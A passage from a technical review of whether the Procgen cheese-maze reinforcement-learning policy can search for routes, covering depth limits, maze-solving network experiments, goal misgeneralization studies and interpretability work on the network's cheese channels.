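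The padded mazes come in twelve odd sizes from 3×3 to 25×25. In all but the 3×3 mazes, the route from corner to corner exceeds 5.5 cells, although the staircase allowance brings a few of the 5×5 routes within range. At the start of most episodes, the cheese would therefore be too far away for a policy that could search only by spreading a wave, and the transformers of Ye and colleagues learned a shortcut under similar conditions. However, the mouse is close to the cheese by the end of a successful episode, so training also includes many images with short routes. A policy could learn to search over the last few cells and rely on a spatial heuristic before that.

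### What is left after the cheese channels

The eleven cheese channels sit just after the first residual block of the second block. Eight convolutions come before them, five in the first block and three in the second. Seven come after them, two in the second block and five in the third. A search that starts from the cheese channels can therefore use only those seven convolutions, one pooling layer and the dense layers.

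A signal can travel 48 pixels, or about 19 cells, over those layers before it reaches the dense layer. In the largest maze, with the mouse in the bottom-left corner and the cheese in the top-right, the signal from the cheese channels does not reach the positions around the mouse. Units halfway between them can receive both signals, and the dense layer receives signals from every position. But by this stage, every position on the network's grid is at least one cell wide. To trace a corridor, the network would have to use different channels for different parts of a position, such as one for a corridor along the left edge and another for a corridor along the right.

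Seven convolutions would limit the search only if it began at the cheese channels, and it may not begin there. Mini and colleagues could steer the mouse more reliably by moving the cheese than by editing the eleven channels, and they concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms, which might start earlier. The first eight convolutions could also work out which nearby parts of the maze connect, since that does not depend on where the cheese is, while the cheese's position stays in separate channels. The later layers would then only have to look up which side of a junction the cheese is on.

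### Why the budget is no proof

The derivation shows that the network cannot solve large mazes by spreading a wave one cell at a time. It does not rule out other methods, and there are several reasons to take them seriously.

Counted in two-input gates, the network has a formal serial depth of roughly 225 levels between the image and the action scores, with a 128-channel convolution taking 13. That is about three times the 72 levels of the squaring circuit, but part of the depth goes into reading the picture, and most of the rest only combines channels at nearby positions.

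The channels can partly make up for this. A position on the final grid covers a square about three cells wide, which contains between two and three rooms on average and has perhaps six openings along its border. Recording which openings connect to each other takes 15 yes-or-no entries, one for each pair, and the network has 128 channels. This record is the block summary from the merging method, and the network's size does not rule it out.

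Pooling also gives the network part of the hierarchy that merging needs, but the convolutional layers stop at an 8×8 grid, which leaves 64 patches to join. The four convolutions on that grid can combine neighbouring patches. Each one reaches three patches across, so together they span nine, but a route that winds back and forth between the same patches would still need more than four rounds of merging. The dense layer receives all 64 summaries at once, but it can only take weighted sums, set the negative ones to zero and pass 256 results to the policy head, so it cannot follow a chain of connections from patch to patch. A single layer of this kind could store an answer for every arrangement of summaries if it had enough units, but 256 is far too few.

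*Impoola* (2025) gives some indirect evidence on how much the dense layer matters. It replaces the long list with an average over all positions on the final grid, which leaves one number per channel and discards where each value came from. In a network as wide as the maze policy, this would shrink the dense layer from 2.1 million parameters to about 33,000. The dense layer could then no longer join particular patches, so the convolutions would have to carry all the relevant information to the mouse's position. Scores on the Procgen benchmark rose, especially on unseen levels, and they rose most in games whose view does not follow the agent, such as Maze. So learning to relate distant patches in the dense layer does not seem essential to good scores on the benchmark as a whole. This is weak evidence about how the network finds routes, since scores can also rise because the network copes better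 with unfamiliar pictures.

A policy also has to output only one move, not a full solution. At many junctions the wrong exits lead to short dead ends, which are common in mazes built with Kruskal's algorithm. A network could fill those dead ends within its budget and then choose among the remaining exits by direction. That policy would meet the search criterion only within a few cells. Training is more likely to produce it than exact block summaries, because each part of it improves the policy on its own, whereas a summary of connections is of little use until later layers can combine it with others.

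### A test by route length

One could settle the question by placing the mouse at every junction of many mazes, recording the probability that the policy gives to the correct exit, and grouping the results by the number of moves to the cheese. The informative junctions are those where the straight-line direction to the cheese points to a wrong exit, because a spatial heuristic fails there at any distance. With a wave, accuracy would be nearly perfect up to a certain route length and then drop sharply. With block summaries it should decline more slowly, and with dead-end filling it would depend on the length of the wrong branches instead of the route.

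No published study appears to report how far the Procgen policy network can carry information in one pass. Mini and colleagues come closest. They used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The number of moves to the cheese from the decision square, where the two routes part, improved the prediction even when the straight-line distance was already in the model. They also show a pair of mazes in which the straight-line distances are equal but the route to the cheese is longer in one, and there the policy is far less likely to turn towards the cheese. These results suggest that the network measures routes, but the statistical result has another possible explanation. It concerns whole episodes, and a longer route usually has more junctions where the mouse can turn off, so a mouse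 that judged each junction by its immediate surroundings would also reach the cheese less often. The pair of mazes avoids this problem because it shows the choice at the decision square itself, but it is a single example.

Another analysis placed the cheese on each free square of 100 mazes in turn and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gave to the correct moves along the route. This is nearly the right measure, but the results were mapped by the target's position instead of the route's length, and the average includes plain corridor steps, where there is little to decide. A wrong turn may also reflect the policy's attraction to the corner and not a failure to find the cheese. Using a policy trained on the original game, with the cheese anywhere in the maze, would avoid this last problem.

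A cleaner test would use hand-built mazes. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base, where the experimenters recorded four versions of the observation at each step, differing only in the object shown. To test route length, one could keep the object fixed and move a distant opening in the walls, so that the correct first move reverses while the straight-line direction to the cheese stays the same. If the policy's choice reverses when the opening is four cells away but not when it is twenty, the distance at which it stops reversing is the longest path length the network actually takes into account.

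## What happens to trained maze networks when their depth is varied?

Researchers have trained networks on mazes and similar planning problems, changed the number of layers or repeated steps, and counted how many problems they solved. Shallow networks usually do worse, for three possible reasons. A shallow network may be unable to represent a solution, whatever its weights. Some setting of its weights may solve the problem, but training may not find it. Or the training problems may not require a real solution, because a simpler rule scores well on them.

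If the Procgen policy's 15 layers cannot represent a search over long routes, no amount of training will produce one. If the problem is the training or the data, the same network might learn to search under better conditions. A failed training run doesn't prove that a network cannot represent a solution, since the network might have learned one with a longer run or more data.

### A network with the wave built in

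A value iteration network, or VIN, has a planning algorithm built into its layers. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Value Iteration Networks*. The algorithm gives every square of a map a value, which estimates the future reward available from there, and updates all the values repeatedly:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a on square s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing on s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On a map, each update needs only the neighbouring squares, so a convolutional layer with one channel per action can compute the sums. Taking the largest channel at each position completes the update. The network repeats this K times with the same weights, then reads the values around the agent and outputs a move. Its designers fix the algorithm, and training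 determines which squares are rewarding and how the values spread.

A value iteration network (VIN) uses the wave method with numbers in place of marks. Tamar and colleagues point out that a goal L steps away therefore needs at least L updates. They used 10 updates for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28. Their maps have obstacles scattered at random over open ground, and the agent can move in eight directions, so routes are mostly short. Routes across the largest Procgen mazes are much longer, so a VIN would need far more updates.

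Tamar and colleagues trained the VIN to copy an optimal planner's moves and compared it with two shallower networks trained the same way. One was a conventional network with five convolutional layers, and the other had three layers, with first-layer filters that spanned the whole map. They counted how often each network reached the goal on new maps without hitting an obstacle.

| Map | VIN | Five convolutional layers | Three layers, map-wide first filter |
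|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% (10 updates) | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% (20 updates) | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% (36 updates) | 74.2% | 76.6% |

In the three-layer network, the first layer carries information about the goal to every position, yet the network's success falls almost as fast as the five-layer network's. A large receptive field was therefore not enough to prevent the decline. This matters for the Procgen policy because its final units can respond to every pixel.

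Measuring only the share of correct moves would have missed most of this difference. On the 28×28 maps, the VIN's move differed from the planner's 11 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the three-layer network, but the VIN reached the goal far more often. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route, while the other networks learn the easily predicted moves and fail at the rest.

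The table compares networks that differ in more than depth, since only the VIN has an algorithm built in. Tamar and colleagues removed part of that advantage by giving each of the 20 updates its own weights, which turns the planning module into an ordinary feedforward stack of the same depth. This network can represent everything the VIN can, because it could learn the same weights for every update, so any shortfall must come from training. On the 16×16 maps it succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 for the VIN, and with a fifth of the training data the gap widened to 91.9 against 98.2. It still did better than the five-layer network, so a deep feedforward network can learn much of the solution without shared weights, but it needs more data than the VIN.

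Running the algorithm first on a half-resolution copy of the map, then passing the result to the full-resolution stage, reduced K from 36 to 16 on 28×28 maps and raised success slightly, to 98.1 per cent. The pooling layers in the Procgen policy could provide a similar shortcut, but shrinking a map loses more information in a maze with narrow corridors than on open ground.

### When the information cannot arrive

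*ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner test of what a network can represent. Action schema networks, or ASNets, solve planning problems such as stacking blocks. Their layers alternate between actions and facts about the world, such as "the robot is in the hall". Each action connects only to the facts it depends on or changes, so a pair of layers passes information one link along a chain of actions. This limits an ASNet as a receptive field limits a convolutional network.

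To test the limit, Toyer and colleagues placed a robot between two one-way chains of up to five locations, with the goal at the end of one chain. Only the first move matters, because the robot must then follow the chain it chose. They trained networks with one to four fact layers. When a network had at least as many fact layers as the chain had locations, the robot reached the goal in all 30 runs. When it had fewer, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30, about the rate expected from choosing a chain at random.

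The tests used the same problems as the training, so the networks had seen every case. The training data also required a real solution, because no rule based on nearby features can tell the two chains apart. Information about the goal never reaches the output that makes the choice, so a poor training run cannot explain the result either. This is the only experiment discussed here that shows that the networks could not represent a solution and rules out the other two explanations. This result does not carry over to the Procgen policy, which receives information from the whole image and could fail only at combining it.

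Toyer and colleagues also show that a shallow network can solve large problems when they don't require depth. Their standard ASNet had only two fact layers, yet it succeeded in all 30 runs at every size they tested of Triangle Tireworld, a navigation task. The plans for the largest problem were five times as long as those for the smallest. The network succeeded even without the extra inputs they had added to work around the depth limit, such as hints from a conventional planner about which actions a solution must include. A long plan therefore doesn't require a deep network if a local rule gives the right action at each step. Choosing an exit in a maze is more like choosing between the two chains.

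### Training on small mazes and testing on large ones

Researchers can also vary a recurrent network's depth after training by running the same weights for more iterations. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* with networks that repeat a block of four convolutional layers. For comparison, they trained feedforward networks that were identical except that each block had its own weights.

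All the networks were trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells and tested on 10,000 mazes of 13×13 cells. These sizes include the walls, so the mazes have 5×5 and 7×7 rooms. Each network labels every position in the image as on or off the route, and a maze counts as solved only if every label is right. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) scores its own mazes of these sizes by the same rule.

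| Layers in one run | Recurrent: 13×13 mazes solved | Feedforward: 13×13 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 24 | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

Both feedforward and recurrent networks improve with depth, and the recurrent networks outperform the feedforward ones at every depth. A feedforward network could compute the same function as a recurrent network of equal depth by using the same weights in every block, so its lower score cannot come from what it can represent. Sharing weights makes training more likely to find a method that carries over to larger mazes. Deeper networks can represent more, but they may also be easier to train towards a general method, and these scores do not separate the two explanations for the improvement with depth.

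Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 20 iterations, equivalent to 84 layers, and these solved about half of the 13×13 mazes. Running the same networks for five more iterations raised the share to over 70 per cent. The weights and training data stayed the same, so the gain came from additional serial computation. The comparison shows that the method these networks had learned needed that many steps, but not that every solution does. Filters that skip positions, and so reach farther without extra layers, improved the results only slightly.

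The scores are low partly because a maze counts as solved only if the network labels every position correctly. A network that labelled each position correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 81 positions of a 9×9 maze right 44 per cent of the time, and all 169 of a 13×13 maze only 18 per cent of the time. A policy that has to choose one move could therefore do well with a network that rarely outputs a perfect route. Schwarzschild and colleagues' mazes also differ from Procgen's because they were generated by depth-first search, which follows one passage until it gets stuck and then backs up. This tends to produce longer, more winding corridors than Kruskal's algorithm, which Procgen uses, so a network that traces corridors would probably need fewer steps in a Procgen maze of the same size.

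### What the recurrent solvers learn

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues improved on these networks with DT-Net, as it is usually called. It receives the original maze again at every iteration, so the maze remains available throughout the computation. During training, the network runs for a random number of iterations, then continues from the result and is trained to produce the solution after another random number of iterations. This encourages each iteration to make progress from whatever state the network is in.

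Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested DT-Net in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They trained it only on 9×9 mazes, which have 25 rooms. When run for 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze at sizes up to 99×99, which have 2,500 rooms, although they tested only 100 mazes of each size. Running more iterations usually improved its results and never made them worse.

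Tests by Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net solves mazes by dead-end filling. The tests compared its answers with the algorithm's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, including some with loops, on which dead-end filling fails because a loop has no dead end to start from. The two gave the same output, including the same wrong answers, on 98.8 per cent of the mazes. Matching outputs are weaker evidence than matching intermediate steps, and Knutson and colleagues say only that the network emulates the algorithm, though they cite earlier work with some evidence that the steps match too. If DT-Net does run dead-end filling, it meets the search criterion.

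However, DT-Net fails on some mazes that dead-end filling would solve. Its training mazes always started at a dead end, which has one exit. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starting points with several exits, its success on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, and it fell further the more exits the start had. Extra iterations did not help. Maze size and available depth had not changed, so the cause must be the training data. This weakness matters for a maze policy, which has to choose the right exit while the mouse is at a junction.

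Loops had a similar effect, which Knutson and colleagues tried to fix by retraining the networks on mazes that were still 9×9 but in which each wall had a small chance of being open. Even a 1 per cent chance sharply raised accuracy across their test mazes. But as they added more loops to the training data, the networks became worse at extending to larger mazes, and their answers no longer clearly matched any known algorithm. Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. In loop-free mazes with dead-end starts, that algorithm happens to work at any size.

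### Recursive models on 30×30 mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, renewed interest in recurrent maze solvers. They are small recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes on a 30×30 grid. HRM has 27 million parameters and combines a low-level and a high-level transformer module, each with its own memory, according to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026).

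Later work has checked the claims about mazes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM solves 74.5 per cent of the test mazes in Maze-Hard. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that TRM, retrained on limited hardware, gave maze results close to those originally reported. Both HRM and TRM lost accuracy on Sudoku in the same reproduction, so the maze result appears to be more reproducible.

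HRM runs in segments, which are blocks of recurrent steps, and passes its memory from each segment to the next. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* finds that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always does so in the very early segments. The later segments, which would give it time to trace a long route, contribute little. One possible explanation is that HRM's attention layers provide a shortcut like the squaring constructions, so a long route does not need a long computation. But each segment already runs the two modules several times, so an early answer may still use many serial steps.

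HRM's failures also suggest that it does not run an exact algorithm. It sometimes settles into a stable wrong answer. Giving it a version of each maze with the start and end points swapped improved its accuracy. The correct route is the same in both versions, so an exact method would solve both or neither.

A single success rate is not enough to tell whether a recurrent model succeeded because of its depth. Testing this requires comparing the model with a feedforward network of the same serial depth and similar training, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did.

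### Goal-reaching agents with up to 1,000 layers

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of networks that control simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" that walks through mazes to reach a goal. Unlike the networks in the earlier experiments, except ASNets, these get no picture or map of the problem. They have up to 1,024 layers, where about four fully connected layers are usual. The training method, contrastive reinforcement learning, uses no hand-designed rewards. A critic network learns which actions tend to lead to which later positions, and a policy network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly for the current goal.

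Wang and colleagues measured performance as the number of timesteps, out of 1,000, that a robot spends near its goal. When they increased network depth from 4 to 64 layers, the ant robot's average rose from 11 to 286 in a U-shaped maze called U4, and from 61 to 441 in a larger maze. The gains often came in jumps at particular depths, such as 8 layers in the larger maze. Doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers also outperformed even the widest 4-layer networks in the three environments they compared. In the larger maze, deepening the actor helped more than deepening the critic.

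In the U4 maze, the ant must first walk away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gives high scores to positions that are close to the goal in a straight line, even if a wall is in the way. The 64-layer critic gives its highest scores near the goal and lower ones along the path around the wall. The shallow critic therefore learned something very like the spatial heuristic that shallow maze policies might use, while the deep one learned the maze's layout.

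The ant's observation contains only 29 numbers in the larger maze, far too few to include a general map, so the networks apparently have to learn the layout of each maze from experience. A network that has memorized distances in one maze can choose well there without comparing routes when it acts, but it could not handle a new maze. Depth can therefore turn a straight-line rule into good navigation without producing search. The Procgen policy faces a new maze in each episode, so it cannot rely on memorized distances.

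Wang and colleagues also tested whether deeper networks do better because they can represent more or because they explore better and so gather better data. They trained three networks side by side. One, the collector, moved around and recorded its experience, and the other two, one shallow and one deep, learned only from those records. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so better data alone did not explain the benefit of depth. With a 4-layer collector, both learners did badly because the records contained too little useful experience. The experiment cannot show whether the shallow learner is unable to represent a good critic or fails to find one.

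In another test, networks trained with start and goal positions at most 3 units apart and were then tested with positions up to 6 units apart. Four-layer networks solved only the easiest of the new cases, while 64-layer networks sometimes solved the hardest. Deeper networks could therefore, to some extent, combine short trips into longer ones, although all the trips were in the same maze.

The benefits of depth depended on the training algorithm. Three widely used reinforcement learning methods performed no better with more than 4 layers, or performed worse. When the contrastive method learned from a fixed collection of past experience instead of its own exploration, greater depth sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. Making a Procgen policy deeper might therefore not improve it, even if too little depth were what prevents it from searching.

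### From whole routes to single moves

The recurrent maze solvers output a whole route and are trained with the correct label for every position, whereas a policy outputs one move at a time and learns from much sparser feedback. Toyer and colleagues tried to train ASNets with a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly from the outcomes of its actions, but found it too inefficient to finish in a reasonable time and went back to copying a planner. But a policy's task is easier in one respect, because it can still reach the cheese after a wrong turn, while a route with one wrong label counts as a failure.

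One could separate the effects of depth and training in the Procgen policy by training the same 15 convolutional layers to copy a perfect solver and comparing the copy with a policy trained on reward. If the copy chose the right exit even when the cheese was far away, the network would have enough depth, and the reward-trained policy's failures would come from its training.

The nearest existing comparison comes from Tamar and colleagues, who also trained their networks by reinforcement learning. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for every other step, and training moved from short routes to longer ones. On new 8×8 maps, the value iteration network (VIN) reached the goal 90.9 per cent of the time and a network with two convolutional layers 86.9 per cent. On 16×16 maps, the VIN reached it 82.5 per cent of the time and a network with three convolutional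 layers 33.1 per cent, although the convolutional network was trained for twice as many iterations.

Learning from reward probably caused a good part of the shallow network's failure, and its lack of depth was only part of the problem. Tamar and colleagues attribute the gap between this network and the VIN to the VIN's ability to plan. But the five-layer network that learned by copying a planner, which had only two more convolutional layers than the shallow one, succeeded on 87.6 per cent of the 16×16 maps. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the moves available to the agent, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

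## What does the cheese-seeking maze policy compute?

The Procgen maze policy learned from reward alone, in mazes where the cheese was always near one corner. Researchers have since recorded its choices in thousands of mazes, edited its activations and traced signals from its middle layers towards the output. They have learned a lot about what attracts the mouse, but much less about how the network finds a route to it.

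### Training with the cheese near the corner

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks of the same design, one for each whole number n from 1 to 15. For network n, the maze generator put the cheese on a random open cell in the top-right n×n region. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million timesteps, an average of 2,000 per maze. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly runs the current policy and then makes the actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely.

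Networks trained with cheese in a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept favouring the corner until the region was quite large. Networks 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. Mini and colleagues mainly studied network 5, which sometimes did.

Network 5 could have done well in training by simply heading for the top-right region and taking the cheese once it was close. In 3×3 and 5×5 mazes that region covers the whole maze, so training included cheese in every position, but only where routes are short. In the ten larger sizes, training never rewarded the mouse for leaving the route to the corner early.

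Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze this situation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can lose a lot of reward there by pursuing the wrong goal. They prove that if such levels are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues only the wrong goal can fall short of the best possible reward by no more than training tolerates in practice. In their version of the maze, where the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents. Agents did better when the training method kept picking levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

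The training data therefore explain why the mouse tends to go to the corner, but not how it gets there. Each maze is new, so even a mouse that always goes to the same corner has to find a route. A fixed destination makes this easier, because the network can store the corner's position in its weights and doesn't have to combine the wall layout with a target whose position changes between mazes.

### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

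To find out what determines which of the two destinations the mouse reaches, Mini and colleagues ran network 5 for one episode in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 episodes in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the top-right 5×5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

The researchers measured 11 features of each maze. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks, either in a straight line or along the route, and the last was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, then tested it on held-out mazes. Six of the features predicted the outcome better than the baseline.

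| Feature | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% |
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 76.1% |
| Route from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% |
| Route from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region | 73.5% |
| Route from the cheese to the top-right square | 73.2% |
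| Always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese | 71.4% |

The other five features scored between 70.8 and 71.3 per cent. For all six, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the distance was greater. This is surprising for four of the five, which measure how far the decision square is from the corner or its region. If the mouse chose between the cheese and the corner by comparing their distances, it should choose the cheese more often when the corner is farther away. An earlier regression by the same team had found this pattern, but they later judged it to be a statistical artefact.

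Many of the features overlap, so Mini and colleagues narrowed them to three with stable effects: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the straight-line and route distances from the decision square to the cheese. Together these predict the outcome in 82.4 per cent of mazes, with over a third fewer errors than the baseline.

A policy that searched for routes should ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese. Because γ discounts later rewards, cheese t steps away is worth 10γᵗ to the agent. The mouse can't walk through walls, so t depends only on the route. Cheese 12 steps away is worth the same whether it lies just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. Yet straight-line distance improved predictions of whether the mouse would reach the cheese, even when route distance was included. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby in the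 image triggers pursuit of it.

In the three-feature model, when two routes have the same length, the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese that is farther away in a straight line. The route to that cheese is more direct, so a mouse that simply walked towards the cheese would find it easier. The result fits a pull that weakens with distance across the picture, as one would expect from convolutional layers whose units respond mostly to nearby pixels.

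The evidence for the straight-line effect is weaker than the headline claim suggests. The straight-line and route distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. Removing the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, or about 37 of 5,239 mazes. Removing the route distance instead lowers it to 81.9 per cent. Mini and colleagues report that the coefficients of their three chosen features never changed sign in 2,000 regressions on all six features. However, their printed coefficient for this straight-line distance is positive in the six-feature model and negative in the three-feature one.

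Mini and colleagues also repeated the regression for networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes each. A longer route to the cheese made the mouse less likely to reach it in all 13 networks. The straight-line effect was zero in three of them, slightly positive in another, and strongest in network 5, the one they studied most. They are confident about the effect of route distance and more cautious about that of straight-line distance. These results weaken the case that the policy ignores routes and goes by appearance, although a longer route also gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong turn.

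The strongest predictor is the distance from the cheese to the corner. Without this predictor, accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent. In one maze, the mouse takes a four-step detour on its way to the corner to get the cheese. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it ignores cheese two steps off its route. Even a very shallow network could trace a two-step route, so lack of depth cannot explain why the mouse ignored that cheese. Many of the episodes in which it ignores the cheese probably reflect what it learned to pursue, so they are poor evidence about whether it can search.

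### What the network takes to be the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, apparently preferring the colour of its training goal to the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents in simplified 5×5 mazes and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

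An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is strong red plus strong green, so an agent can detect a yellow line in either grid. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of their 100 agents chose the green line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line on a plain black background, they split roughly evenly. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent learns to detect the goal largely through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary.

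This explanation leaves much of the variation unexplained. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Some agents were also outliers. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

A threshold on one colour is therefore nearly enough to detect the target, which takes very little computation and leaves most of the network's depth for finding a path. Results also vary between seeds, so findings about how network 5 handles the goal may not generalize to other networks trained the same way.

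In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), convolutional agents learn to reach one of 12 objects (three colours by four shapes) in 8×8 mazes. Each step gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives +1, so ten wasted steps cancel the goal reward. In Procgen, a wrong turn only discounts the reward slightly, so training puts less pressure on the agent to learn an exact search.

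### The cheese channels

Mini and colleagues looked for a representation of the target about halfway through network 5. The activations there form 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 in all. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 channels in which a patch of high activations moved with it.

To test whether the network uses these 11 channels to locate the cheese, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and ran the rest of the network. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's output. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore mostly carry the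 cheese's position, along with something else that has a weaker effect.

A second measure gave a less clear result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open cell of 30 mazes. Replacing the cheese channels changed the probabilities by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26 per cent with it elsewhere. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Only the cheese channels were sensitive to the cheese's position, but most of the change occurred even when the position stayed the same. The averages are small partly because they include many cells where the cheese matters little. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

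They then edited the target directly. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to +5.5, in one of the channels (number 55), often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze, even if the real cheese was elsewhere. The network's training had included no such edits.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at each open cell in turn, and scored the result by the geometric mean of the probabilities along the route:

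P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t correct moves. Choosing evenly among the five possible actions would give 0.2. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are probabilities per step, so at 0.695 the mouse would have under a 3 per cent chance of walking a ten-step route without deviating, though it could still arrive after detours. Placing real cheese on the target cell worked better than either edit.

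Retargeting can help show whether the policy searches, because it gives the later layers a new destination without changing the maze. If the seven convolutional layers after the cheese channels held a general route-finder, it should lead the mouse to any cell within its reach. The edits raised the probability of reaching cells at every distance, but they worked less well in larger mazes and for targets farther from the route between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner.

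This pattern has two possible explanations. The later layers may mostly steer the mouse towards the corner and use the target to determine where it turns off, which works for short side branches but not for long ones. Or they may find the whole route, but the policy's tendency to go to the corner outweighs the edited target, as it often outweighs real cheese. Repeating the edits in a network trained with the cheese anywhere in the maze would distinguish between these explanations.

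### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also changed the mouse's behaviour by editing the network's activations. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting point, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step.

The mouse now mostly ignored the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards it at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. A random vector of similar size made the policy incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. In some mazes, but not all, the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there.

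Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. This makes more sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place than if it represents how much the mouse wants cheese. Subtracting it would then remove the network's information about the cheese, while adding it would only repeat information the network already has. If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. The vector from one maze also works in another only if the cheese is within about two cells of the same position, which supports the location interpretation.

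A similar vector exists for the corner. Mini and colleagues extended the maze's top-right path upward and took the difference in activations between the altered and original versions. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes, so the network seems to handle the two attractions at least partly separately.

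### From a location to a direction

The cheese channels encode a location, but the policy has to output a move. How the network converts that location into a move matters most for search, and researchers understand it least.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the early layers of a maze network from the same study. They grouped the positions on a layer's grid by how similar their activations were, then coloured each group. The first convolutional layer mainly detects edges and corners. In the second, activations related to the mouse spread out around it, with one pattern along the path to the right and another along the path upward. Trim and Grayston suggest that this may be the start of a flood fill, which is another name for the wave method.

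If Trim and Grayston are right, this would be an ingredient of search, since each branch with its own pattern would be a candidate. But a unit in the second convolutional layer has a receptive field of 9 pixels, so the mouse can influence units at most 4 pixels away, about 1.6 cells. Any convolution spreads an object's influence to its surroundings. A flood fill has to follow corridors for many cells and stop at walls, and Trim and Grayston did not test whether the pattern does so in later layers.

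They also suggest that the network may have dropped short dead ends from its representation of the maze by the layer that contains the cheese channels, where the groups were much harder to interpret. This would amount to filling dead ends over a few cells, which the network could do, but this suggestion is also untested. One could test it by adding a short dead end to a maze and checking whether the resulting difference in activations fades from layer to layer.

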